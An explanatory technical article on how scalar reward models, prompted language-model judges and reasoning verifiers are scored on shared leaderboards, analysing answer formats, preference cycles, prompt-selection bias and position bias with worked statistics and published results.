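# Comparing scalar reward models, language-model judges and reasoning verifiers on one leaderboard

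## What the three kinds of evaluator are and how one accuracy score covers them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates how good the answer is. Most reward models are language models adapted for this task. They came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train another language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

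Researchers have ranked reward models on public leaderboards since 2024, and these leaderboards now include three kinds of system. A scalar reward model outputs one number for each answer. A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to compare or rate answers but has not been trained for this task. A reasoning verifier has been trained for it, and writes out an analysis before its verdict. "Generative judge" means any system that gives its verdict as text. All three kinds are scored by the percentage of choices they get right, and this score can cover such different systems only because it depends on so little of their output.

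### Scalar reward models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard construction of a scalar reward model. A language model takes the prompt and one answer and turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. An added output layer computes a single score from the last token's list. The model generates no text and scores each answer independently of the others.

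The training data contain no scores, though. Labellers only mark one answer of each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, so something has to connect scores with choices. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that the first answer wins is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

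Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. Then $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, and dividing 3.32 by the sum of the two gives about 0.69. On this model a labeller would pick the first answer roughly seven times in ten. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

If the labeller chose the first answer, the loss for this pair is 0.37. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.17, and training makes a larger update to close or reverse the gap.

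The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a 1.2 from another reward model. For this reason, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, converted scores to ranks before comparing how different reward models treat the same answers.

Some scalar reward models are trained without pairs. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe "discriminative verifiers", which are trained on single solutions to maths problems, each labelled correct or incorrect. They give each solution a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that it is correct. Accuracy can be computed from these scores in the same way as from those of models trained on pairs.

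### Prompted judges

A prompted judge needs only instructions. An influential set comes from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark of 2023, and Lambert reprints it. The prompt contains a user's question and the answers of assistants A and B. It tells the model to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, to disregard the order and length of the answers, to write a short explanation, and to finish with a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. A few lines of ordinary code then find the letter and discard the rest. (Whether the model really does disregard the order is something one has to measure.)

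The other common output is a rating. Malik and colleagues had judges rate each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call, then treated the ratings as rewards. A judge used this way works much like a scalar reward model with ten possible outputs. With only ten ratings available, the judges tended to give the same rating to several of the four answers to a prompt. In the letter version of the same test, the judge received all four answers at once and had to name the best.

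### Reasoning verifiers

Zhang and colleagues give a short example in which the task is to calculate how much Tim saves each month by replacing cable with streaming. He cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He then takes Netflix for 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off as a bundle. The candidate solution misses the word "each", so it prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16 and gives an answer of 42 dollars. The correct answer is 34 dollars.

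The verifier receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to verify step by step. It works through the solution and marks the third step as incorrect, because two services at $10 each cost $20, and 80% of $20 is $16. A fixed yes-or-no question about whether the answer is correct follows the analysis, and the next token is "No".

One could stop there and record a zero. But a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before the software picks one, and Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as the score:

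$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I)$$

Here $v$ is the analysis and $I$ is the closing question. Because the analysis differs from run to run, the final score is the average of the probabilities from 32 runs. The flawed solution scores 0.0015, whereas a discriminative verifier gave it 0.999.

That example is a showpiece, and a second one shows more about what the average contains. A solution to a problem about the equation of a line has an algebra mistake, and the printed analysis catches it and ends in "No", yet the averaged score is 0.438. Either many of the other analyses missed the mistake or the verifier was far from certain of its closing tokens, and a single verdict would have hidden that disagreement or uncertainty.

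A token's probability can serve as a score even without reasoning or a yes-or-no question. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that outputs "Yes" or "No" directly, and its score is again the probability of "Yes". For a judge that must end on A or B, one can divide the probability of "A" by the sum of the probabilities of "A" and "B", so 0.62 and 0.31 give 0.67. The result corresponds to the Bradley-Terry probability for the pair, not to the score of either answer. This difference matters when building training rewards from token probabilities.

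Newer verifiers often train on pairs from the start. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list the differences between two answers and separate the material ones from matters of style and length. The model then turns the material differences into a rubric (a list of criteria) and applies each criterion to both answers before it outputs A or B. It first learns to imitate 50,000 such analyses written by a much larger language model. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons that it had been getting right only some of the time, and a wrong final letter gets zero reward however good the analysis looks.

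The MT-Bench prompt also produces an explanation before the letter, so telling a prompted judge from a reasoning verifier requires knowing how each was trained, because the text alone does not separate them. Publications categorize these systems differently, so the label in a results table is weak evidence of what a system is. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as one topic, *CAMEL* (2026) sorts its baselines into scalar and generative, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) puts prompted judges in a third family.

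### From verdicts to right and wrong

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the system prefers the answer labelled better. Coin flips get 50%. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts on which the system puts the one correct answer above three wrong ones, and guessing gets 25%. With $y^+$ for the correct answer and $y^-_j$ for the wrong ones, a prompt counts as right when

$$r(x,y^+) > \max_j \, r(x,y^-_j)$$

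The correct answer has to beat one wrong answer in the pairwise case and three in the four-answer case. An evaluator that answers with a letter gives no score $r$, but the letter identifies the winner, which is all that the inequality between scores establishes.

| Output of the system | Counts as right in a pair | Counts as right in a choice of four |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | The better answer has the higher score | The correct answer has the highest score |
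| Rating from 1 to 10 | The better answer has the higher rating | The correct answer has the highest rating |
| Probability of "Yes" | The better answer has the higher probability | The correct answer has the highest probability |
| Letter, with or without reasoning before it | The letter names the better answer | The letter names the correct answer |
| Probability of "A" against "B" | The better answer has more than 0.5 | Requires several pairwise comparisons |

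Most of the information disappears on the way. A score of 1.2 against 0.4 is a win, and so is 1.2 against 1.19. The verifier that gave a wrong solution 0.0015 gets no more credit than one that gave it 0.438, provided that the correct solution scored higher both times. (RewardBench 2 does take margins into account in one of its six domains.)

The two percentages are also on different scales, because random guessing scores 50% on pairwise comparisons and 25% on best-of-four. An accuracy of 70% is therefore two-fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score on pairwise comparisons, but three-fifths of the way on best-of-four.

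### How the families came to share a table

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first of these leaderboards. The team built it because people had studied finished chatbots at length but had paid little attention to the reward models behind them. They collected prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, and counted a win whenever a model scored the chosen answer higher. They tested more than 80 models this way.

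The scoring rule assumes that each answer gets its own number, which suits scalar reward models. But from the beginning, the table also included generative models and chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model's score for an answer came from how much more probable the answer was under the trained model than under the model before training. Small icons beside the names marked each system's type.

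RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the evaluator chooses among four responses instead of two. Malik and colleagues wanted more room between strong models' scores and chance. In their table of top systems, a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led with an average of 84.1. The larger version of LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI, scored 82.1, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. The table marks language-model judges, including LMUnit and Gemini, with the same asterisk, so the asterisk doesn't show which judges were trained for the task.

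Papers that introduce a new reward model now print similar tables that mix kinds of evaluator, and the choice of which models to include deserves as much suspicion as the scores. Chen and colleagues rank prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models by their average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another pairwise benchmark. GPT-4o scores 79.6, the best scalar model 79.1, and the larger RightDiff model 81.1. They conclude that this RightDiff model surpasses all open-source reward models and leading proprietary judges.

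That is true of the rows in the table, but the prompted judges there all date from 2024, and the scalar block leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists that model at 93.7 and 82.6 on the same two benchmarks, an average of about 88. The two papers may differ in some details of scoring, but those would hardly account for seven points.

General statements about which family is better also conflict. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on the benchmarks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from direct comparisons that generative models typically do better than scalar models with the same base model, at least in some reasoning tasks and especially for picking answers. Both can be right, because leaderboards compare reward models built on different base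 models.

### What people use the evaluators for

The simplest use is grading finished models. A judge compares two chatbots' answers over a test set, and the share of wins is the result. The judge only needs to give a letter naming the better answer. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, use language-model judges in this way. Random errors in single verdicts largely average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not.

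In best-of-N selection, a language model generates $N$ answers to the same prompt and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

Choosing among a model's answers leaves its weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used their reasoning verifier to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the share of grade-school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Best-of-four accuracy tests this use almost directly, except that real samples may contain several correct answers, or none.

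Evaluators also supply rewards for training. The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In training, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the optimiser cannot use the scores to favour one over another. The aim is a dense training reward, meaning a graded score for every answer the policy samples, fine enough to tell most of them apart.

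In reinforcement learning, "dense" often means that a reward comes at each step instead of once at the end. Liu and colleagues use it that way for process reward models, which score every step of a chain of reasoning, and Lambert writes of a dense reward for each token. A scalar reward model that gives each finished answer one number is sparse in this sense, even though its fine grading makes it dense in the other.

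## Choosing the question each system answers: one score, a pair or a choice of four

An evaluator can rate one answer at a time, compare two answers, or pick the best of several. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these formats pointwise, pairwise and listwise. In its results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model working only from a prompt, scored 80.7 on RewardBench when it rated each answer separately and 93.4 when it saw the two answers together. The best scalar reward model in the same table, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8, which is about level with Gemini's pairwise score and 13 points above its pointwise score.

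### Which system can use which format

A scalar reward model can only rate one response at a time, so its results on pairs or sets of four come from comparing its scores. A prompted judge can rate one response, compare a pair or choose from four, since changing the format only requires changing the instructions. A reasoning verifier's training determines which of these it can do. The verifier of Zhang and colleagues rates single solutions, whereas RightDiff needs two answers because it begins by listing their differences.

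Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on all three formats. TIR-Judge is a family of judges that can write and run Python code before giving a verdict. In the pairwise and listwise examples, the judge is rewarded for picking the right answer. In the pointwise examples, it scores the good and the bad answer separately and is rewarded only if the good one scores higher.

Even after this training, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher when comparing pairs of answers (75.7) than when rating answers (70.3) on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of maths, science, coding and other questions with checkable answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a larger gap (74.8 and 61.9). The small Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored about the same either way (60.4 and 60.6), so the advantage of pairs is common but not universal.

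A likely reason for the advantage is that differences between two answers help the judge locate mistakes. If two solutions have different numbers at the fourth step, the judge can check that step first, but with a single solution it has no such clue. Pointwise ratings also often tie, which can lower the judge's score even when it interpreted both answers correctly.

### Preferences that run in a circle

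If a scalar model scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C, because its scores are ordinary numbers. Its ranking may be entirely wrong, but it cannot contain a cycle. The same is true of a judge that rates each answer once and keeps the ratings.

A pairwise judge, by contrast, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each prompt contains only two of the three answers. This can happen when the judge's criteria shift between comparisons, for example if a factual error decides the first, a missing step the second and tone the third. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this shift "situational preference".

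One test for contradictions used 650 questions with six answers each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. Inconsistency was measured as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. When the six answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 1.1 changes per question. When all six came from a single model, as they do in reinforcement learning, its verdicts needed 4.1.

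Most of those changes, however, have little to do with cycles. The measure also counts pairs whose verdict was inconsistent when the answers were swapped, and each of these needs at least one change. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of the 15 pairs, an average of 3.75 pairs per question. That leaves only about 0.3 of the 4.1 changes for contradictions between different pairs. This remainder may understate the cycles, because one can settle an inconsistent pair in whichever direction breaks a cycle, but cycles still look like a smaller problem than the 4.1 figure suggests.

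People produce cycles too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge a sample of 50 questions, and on the harder set the students' verdicts needed 6.5 changes per question. Inconsistency between the two orders accounts for at least 5.0 of these, which leaves at most 1.5, several times Gemini's remainder. Different students judged the two orders of a pair, so the result describes the group rather than any one student, and a group can produce a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent.

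Feng and colleagues kept the criteria fixed by having judges write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair. The share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1% and the number of changes by 11.0%. This supports their explanation, but most of the contradictions remained, so shifting criteria may be only part of the cause.

Among the judges tested, GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement between its ratings of single answers and its own pairwise verdicts, with 78% on the easier set and 42% on the harder one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 69% and 33%. Equal ratings may explain a good part of the low figures, but a pointwise result can't substitute for a pairwise result from the same model.

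A preference cycle can't be detected from pairwise accuracy, because a leaderboard scores each pair separately. It becomes a problem when someone needs to pick the best of four answers or assign a reward to each.

### Converting pairwise accuracy into best-of-four accuracy

Take a judge that is right on 80% of pairs, and a prompt with one correct answer and three wrong ones. If the judge's errors in the three comparisons are independent, the correct answer beats all three wrong ones with probability

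$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

A scalar model with the same pairwise accuracy does better. Assume that the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $d$, that the scores of wrong answers follow one with mean 0, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so pairwise accuracy is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 80% requires $d \approx 1.19$. Best-of-four accuracy is the probability that one draw from the higher distribution exceeds three draws from the lower:

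$$\int \varphi(s-d)\,\Phi(s)^3\,ds \approx 0.61$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. The result is ten points above the 51% for independent comparisons.

The gap arises because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct answer. If that score is high, the answer tends to win all three. If it is low, the answer may lose two or three at once, but the prompt still counts as only one failure, so the errors are concentrated on fewer prompts. The correct answer has an 80% chance of beating the first wrong answer, an 86% chance of beating the second if it beat the first, and an 89% chance of beating the third if it beat both. Multiplying these gives a 61% chance of winning all three.

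| Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four, independent comparisons | Best-of-four, scalar model with normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 60% | 22% | 35% |
| 70% | 34% | 47% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% |

In the top row, a coin-flipping judge gets 12.5%, while a random guess would get 25%. The judge scores lower because its coin flips are independent, so on half of all prompts none of the four answers beats the other three.

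The method of finding the winner also affects a judge's accuracy. In a knockout tournament, the correct answer has to win only a semi-final and a final, so a judge with 80% pairwise accuracy picks it 64% of the time. That falls to 51% if the correct answer must beat all three rivals. A scalar model gets the same result with either method, because the answer with the highest score always wins.

Real evaluators may not fit either model. If an evaluator is 80% accurate against each of three wrong answers, its chance of ranking the correct answer above all three can be anywhere from 40%, if its errors never fall on the same prompt, to 80%, if they always do. Some prompts are harder than others, so a pairwise judge's errors also tend to fall on the same prompts, and a real judge will probably score above the 51% that independent errors would give.

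I would not rank systems by such a conversion, but it helps explain a drop in score between benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8 on RewardBench, which the formula for normally distributed scores converts to about 86% on a choice of four. Its average on RewardBench 2 is 75.8. By this rough estimate, the format accounts for about 8 of the 18 lost points, and harder prompts and different domains account for the rest.

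### The better of two prompts

RewardBench 2 avoids the conversion by testing generative judges directly on sets of four. Malik and colleagues ran each judge with both the best-of-four prompt and the rating prompt, and published the better result. They say it is still unclear how best to prompt a judge, and they wanted to give language models the best chance. This is reasonable, since one bad prompt could make a good judge look poor.

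The rule does push scores upwards, however. Suppose that both prompts are equally good and that their measured accuracies have independent errors with standard error $\sigma$. The higher of the two then exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published domain scores and domain sizes (102 to 495 questions) imply a standard error of about 1.1 points on the six-domain average, if one treats the Ties domain as plain accuracy. The expected bias is then about 0.6 points if the two prompts' errors are independent. Both prompts use the same questions, so their errors are probably correlated and the real bias smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.4 points.

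A bias of this size matters only when models have close scores, as some in the table do. Claude Opus 4 and the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B both have 76.5, so a correction of a few tenths of a point would put Claude behind. Picking the better prompt separately in each domain would be worse, because it could bias the average score by up to about 1.4 points.

If one prompt is much better than the other, this statistical bias almost vanishes, because the same prompt would score higher on any sample of questions. The judge has still had two attempts, while a scalar model had one. Someone running a new comparison can choose the prompt on a separate set of questions or publish both results, which requires no further runs.

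### Shared templates and native ones

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluators on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. General models all share one template, trained generative judges get the template that fits their training, and scalar models get no evaluation prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 86.9, while the best trained generative judge scores 78.3 and the best scalar model 78.1. Huang and colleagues conclude that general models substantially outperform most trained reward models.

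That description of the table is fair, but it does not isolate the effect of the family. The general model Qwen3-8B scored 75.7 with the shared template, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model of the same size and lineage, scored 78.1. The general models also received both answers in each pair, which a scalar model never does. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, receiving both raised its score by more than Claude's nine-point lead here.

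In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that pairwise tests and best-of-N selection only require an evaluator to pick a winner, while training a policy depends on how the evaluator ranks many answers of varying quality. Their benchmark has 842 instructions with about seven answers each. General models compare every pair of answers, and an Elo calculation, the rating method used in chess, converts the wins and losses into one number per answer. This gives the result the same form as a scalar model's output, but it also removes any cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

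Wen and colleagues then use Kendall's correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation) to measure how well each ranking matches preferences derived from human annotation. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.513 and the best scalar model 0.133. The protocol favours the general models because they judge the seven answers in 21 pairwise comparisons. Each answer appears in six of these, so some random errors cancel out, whereas a scalar model reads each answer only once. This advantage can't explain the whole gap, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also had it and reached only 0.054.

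Comparisons also become unreliable when a table borrows scores from another protocol. Xu and colleagues tested TIR-Judge-Zero 8B on RewardBench 2 in the listwise format and reported an average of 73.4, or 96% of Claude Opus 4's 76.5. They used Claude's domain scores from Malik and colleagues, who tested it under the better-of-two rule. Claude's average also includes the Ties domain, while TIR-Judge's does not. On the five domains that both cover, Claude averages 75.0 and TIR-Judge 73.3, so the gap is smaller than Xu and colleagues reported.

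Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, warning that the pairwise results they report are not directly comparable with the scores of scalar reward models. They work at Gnani.AI, which develops models for Indian languages, and trained a judge that reads two answers, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. It scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, against 87.3 for a generative judge with 235 billion parameters.

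The warning applies even though their judge gives each answer a score, because it reads both answers before scoring either. In training, the judge earned four points of reward for a correct ranking and lost half a point whenever its scores and its ranking disagreed. Developers can therefore use training to discourage the kind of disagreement between formats that Feng and colleagues found.

One shared format would separate an evaluator's quality from the help it gets from the format. Scalar models can only rate single answers, so a format shared by every system has to be pointwise. Every system would then have the same information, and nobody could gain by choosing a favourable question. But RightDiff could not take part, and a judge trained on another template would lose points for unfamiliar instructions as well as for bad judgement. Few people would choose to use Gemini 2.5 Flash in a format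 that lowers its score by 13 points.

Testing each system in its native format comes closer to how people would use it. But the score then reflects the model, prompt and format together, so a reader comparing scalar models with judges cannot tell which of these explains the result. A shared template for general models, as in LegalRewardBench, limits prompt tuning but does not remove the larger difference between systems that see one answer at a time and those that see two.

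The choice between formats should depend on the intended use. Someone who wants to compare two chatbots can rely on pairwise results. Someone who needs a separate score for each of many samples should look at pointwise results first, because a judge's accuracy on pairs may not carry over. In WorldReasonBench, pairwise comparison did better on agreement and single scores did better on calibration, which is some evidence that the formats have different strengths. However, the benchmark covers video, so it is only weak evidence about text.

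For a table that serves both uses, the practical solution is to run every prompted judge in both formats and report the results in separate columns. Scalar models belong in the pointwise column because they also read one answer at a time. A judge that works only on pairs gets an empty cell in that column, which is more informative than a number from a different test.

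## Controlling for the order in which answers are shown

When a judge compares two answers in one prompt, their order can decide the verdict. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) asked language models to pick the correct proof from a pair of mathematical proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write such proofs, was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. A leaderboard could report either number, or one in between, depending on how it arranges the answers and combines the verdicts.

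### Why scalar models do not have this error

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the answers cannot change the winner. A pairwise judge reads both answers in a single text, one after the other, and must give its verdict as a letter that refers to an answer's position. It may therefore favour the earlier answer, the later answer or the letter A.

To measure the effect, suppose that the judge gives each pair a number $s$, which is positive when it picks the answer in the first slot. (For a judge that ends on A or B, $s$ can be the logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by that of "B".) Write $c$ for the preferred answer and $r$ for the rejected one. Running the pair in both orders gives $s(c,r)$ and $s(r,c)$, from which one can compute a content part $C$ and an order part $O$:

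$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\right], \qquad O = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\right]$$

The score is $C + O$ when the preferred answer is shown first and $O - C$ when it is shown second, where $C$ is the effect of content and $O$ is the effect of order. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the judge picks the first slot both times, so it is right once and wrong once. But its preference for the first slot is weaker when the rejected answer is there. The scores give $C = 0.5$ and $O = 1.5$, and the judgment based on content is correct because $C$ is positive.

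A judge is right in both orders only if $C$ is larger than the absolute value of $O$. A judge with a modest lean towards one slot can therefore still do well on easy pairs, where $C$ is large, but the same lean determines its verdict on pairs that are hard to tell apart. For a scalar model, $s$ is the difference between two separate scores, so $O$ is exactly zero.

### A 95% result that became 65%

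The decomposition comes from *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a preprint whose third version withdraws the main results of its first. Kirin trained a small network to predict which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. The network's input was the internal states for both replies from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs its layers four times for each token. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy and claimed that the network outperformed reward models, whose accuracy it put at 72% to 75%.

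Every test pair had the preferred reply in the first slot. When Kirin repeated the test on all 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9% in this order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. The network picked the first slot in both orders on 75.8% of the pairs. Averaging its outputs over the two orders, so that only content counted, gave an accuracy of 64.7%. Kirin also withdrew the claim about reward models.

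Scalar reward models avoid position bias by reading each answer separately, not by outputting a number. Kirin's network also outputs only a number, but its score can still depend on the order of the replies. It starts from the difference between the two replies' states, which changes sign when the replies are swapped, but nothing in its later layers forces the final score to change sign too.

Kirin had checked for an order effect in the first version by swapping the replies on 100 pairs and correlating the scores in the two orders. The correlation was −0.94, which looked like the behaviour of a sound evaluator, but adding a constant to all the scores does not change a correlation. If $O$ were the same for every pair, $s(r,c)$ would equal $2O - s(c,r)$, and the correlation would be exactly −1 however large $O$ was. The average order part was +1.26, and computing accuracy on the swapped pairs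 would have revealed it.

The offset also produced a false account of training. These are Kirin's results after each pass through the training data:

| Training pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, both orders averaged | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

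Only the offset rose and fell during training. The first version wrongly described this as a peak in accuracy after the second pass followed by a collapse, and it credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right moment. The checkpoint with the best apparent accuracy had the strongest preference for the first slot. Anyone who compares checkpoints of a judge with the answers in a fixed order risks choosing the most biased one.

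Two other errors affected Kirin's simpler linear classifiers. One classifier had been tested on copies of its training pairs with the replies swapped, and its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% once no pair was used for both training and testing. In the second version, cutting off the ends of long conversations had removed the only part where the replies differed. This was partly why 649 of 8,000 pairs were identical, and the scoring rule counted each as wrong.

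### How much order matters for other judges

Order affects reasoning verifiers too, though less than it affected Kirin's network. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning verifier RRM-7B on PPE-IFEval, which measures whether judges can detect that an answer has broken an explicit instruction. It scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in the other. On the ordinary chat questions of RewardBench, it scored 82.1 and 73.9. The larger gap on PPE-IFEval fits the decomposition. With the order mixed, RRM-7B scores only 51.0 there, barely above chance, so the content part is weak and the verdict depends mostly on the slot.

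RM-R1-7B, another reasoning verifier, was less sensitive to answer order. For the version built on Qwen-2.5, the largest gap between the two orders was 11.9 points (81.8 and 69.9 on InfoBench, another test of instruction following), and the gap was below one point on three of the six benchmarks. The version built on a DeepSeek model had gaps ranging from 1.9 to 9.9 points. Training a model to reason before its verdict therefore doesn't remove position bias, and because the gap varies by benchmark, one swap test on one benchmark can't establish its size.

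The gap between the two accuracies also hides part of the problem. Ulusan and colleagues used 250 pairs of proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check a proof. They published each judge's accuracy in both orders and the share of pairs it got right both times, from which one can work out the rest:

| Judge | Right in both orders | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Wrong in both orders | Mean accuracy |
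|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 25.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 30.0% | 18.9% | 11.4% | 64.2% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44.4% | 5.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2% | 23.1% | 19.2% | 32.5% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9.4% | 85.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 52.4% |

(The split assumes that every call produced a verdict. A missing verdict would count as an error and end up in the wrong column.)

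Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.0 with the correct proof first and 69.7 with it second. The 15.3-point gap is the difference between the two slot columns. Their sum, 35%, is the share of pairs on which the model changed its choice when the order was swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its choice on 42% of the pairs, but its gap is only 3.9 points because its reversals in the two directions nearly cancel.

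The order may not have caused those reversals. Ulusan and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 1.0, where a model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so some verdicts would have changed even without a swap. Random variation should split the reversals about equally between the two slot columns, as with Gemini, while a general preference for one slot puts most of them in one column, as with DeepSeek-Prover. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would help separate the two causes, but each repeat has to be a new call. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that the service relaying the calls had at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats.

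Anand also measured how answer order affects comparisons between chatbots. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 prompts, in both orders. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. In 53 published comparisons of win rates, the median claimed improvement was 7.0 points.

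Anand concludes from these figures that an evaluation with unbalanced order has a bias 1.23 times the typical effect in the worst arrangement, where one system always comes first and its rival always second. If a system always comes first against the baseline, its win rate is about 4.3 points above the average of the two orders. If two systems both come first against the same baseline, most of the advantage cancels when they are compared with each other, but the variation between systems remains.

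Few publications give readers enough information to make this correction. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with a language-model judge, 15.9% controlled the presentation order. (The paper gives the number of papers behind this percentage as 92 in one place and 227 in another.)

### Rules for combining the two orders

In a hypothetical test, a language-model judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It is right in both orders on 60 pairs and wrong in both on 10. It picks whichever answer is shown first on 25 pairs and whichever is shown second on the other 5. A scalar reward model gets 72 of the same pairs right, regardless of order.

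| Scoring rule | Judge | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always first | 85 | 72 |
| Preferred answer always second | 65 | 72 |
| One random order for each pair | 75 on average | 72 |
| Mean accuracy over both orders | 75 | 72 |
| Right in both orders | 60 | 72 |

The judge leads by 13 points or trails by 12, although its verdicts are the same throughout.

Randomizing the order requires no extra computation and removes the systematic advantage, but chance still affects the score. Each of the 30 pairs decided by slot becomes a coin flip, which adds a standard deviation of about 2.7 points on 100 pairs, or 0.6 points on 2,000 pairs with the same share decided by slot. Chance may have affected one published result. On FollowBench, another instruction-following test, the DeepSeek version of RM-R1-7B scored 79.0 and 70.6 in the two fixed orders. A random mixture should score near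 75, but the mixed run scored 69.7, below both. Variation in the judge's own output may also have contributed.

"Averaging both orders" can mean averaging the two accuracies, which gives half credit for every pair decided by slot, or averaging the scores first and then counting how often the content part is positive. For Kirin's network, the first method gives 57.1% and the second 64.7%. The second is higher because the scores still held some information about pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted, and the averaged scores got about 60% of those pairs right. In the example, the second method could give anything from 60 to 90, or 78 if the scores were as informative as Kirin's. The second method needs a number from each call, so a judge that outputs only a letter can be scored only by the first.

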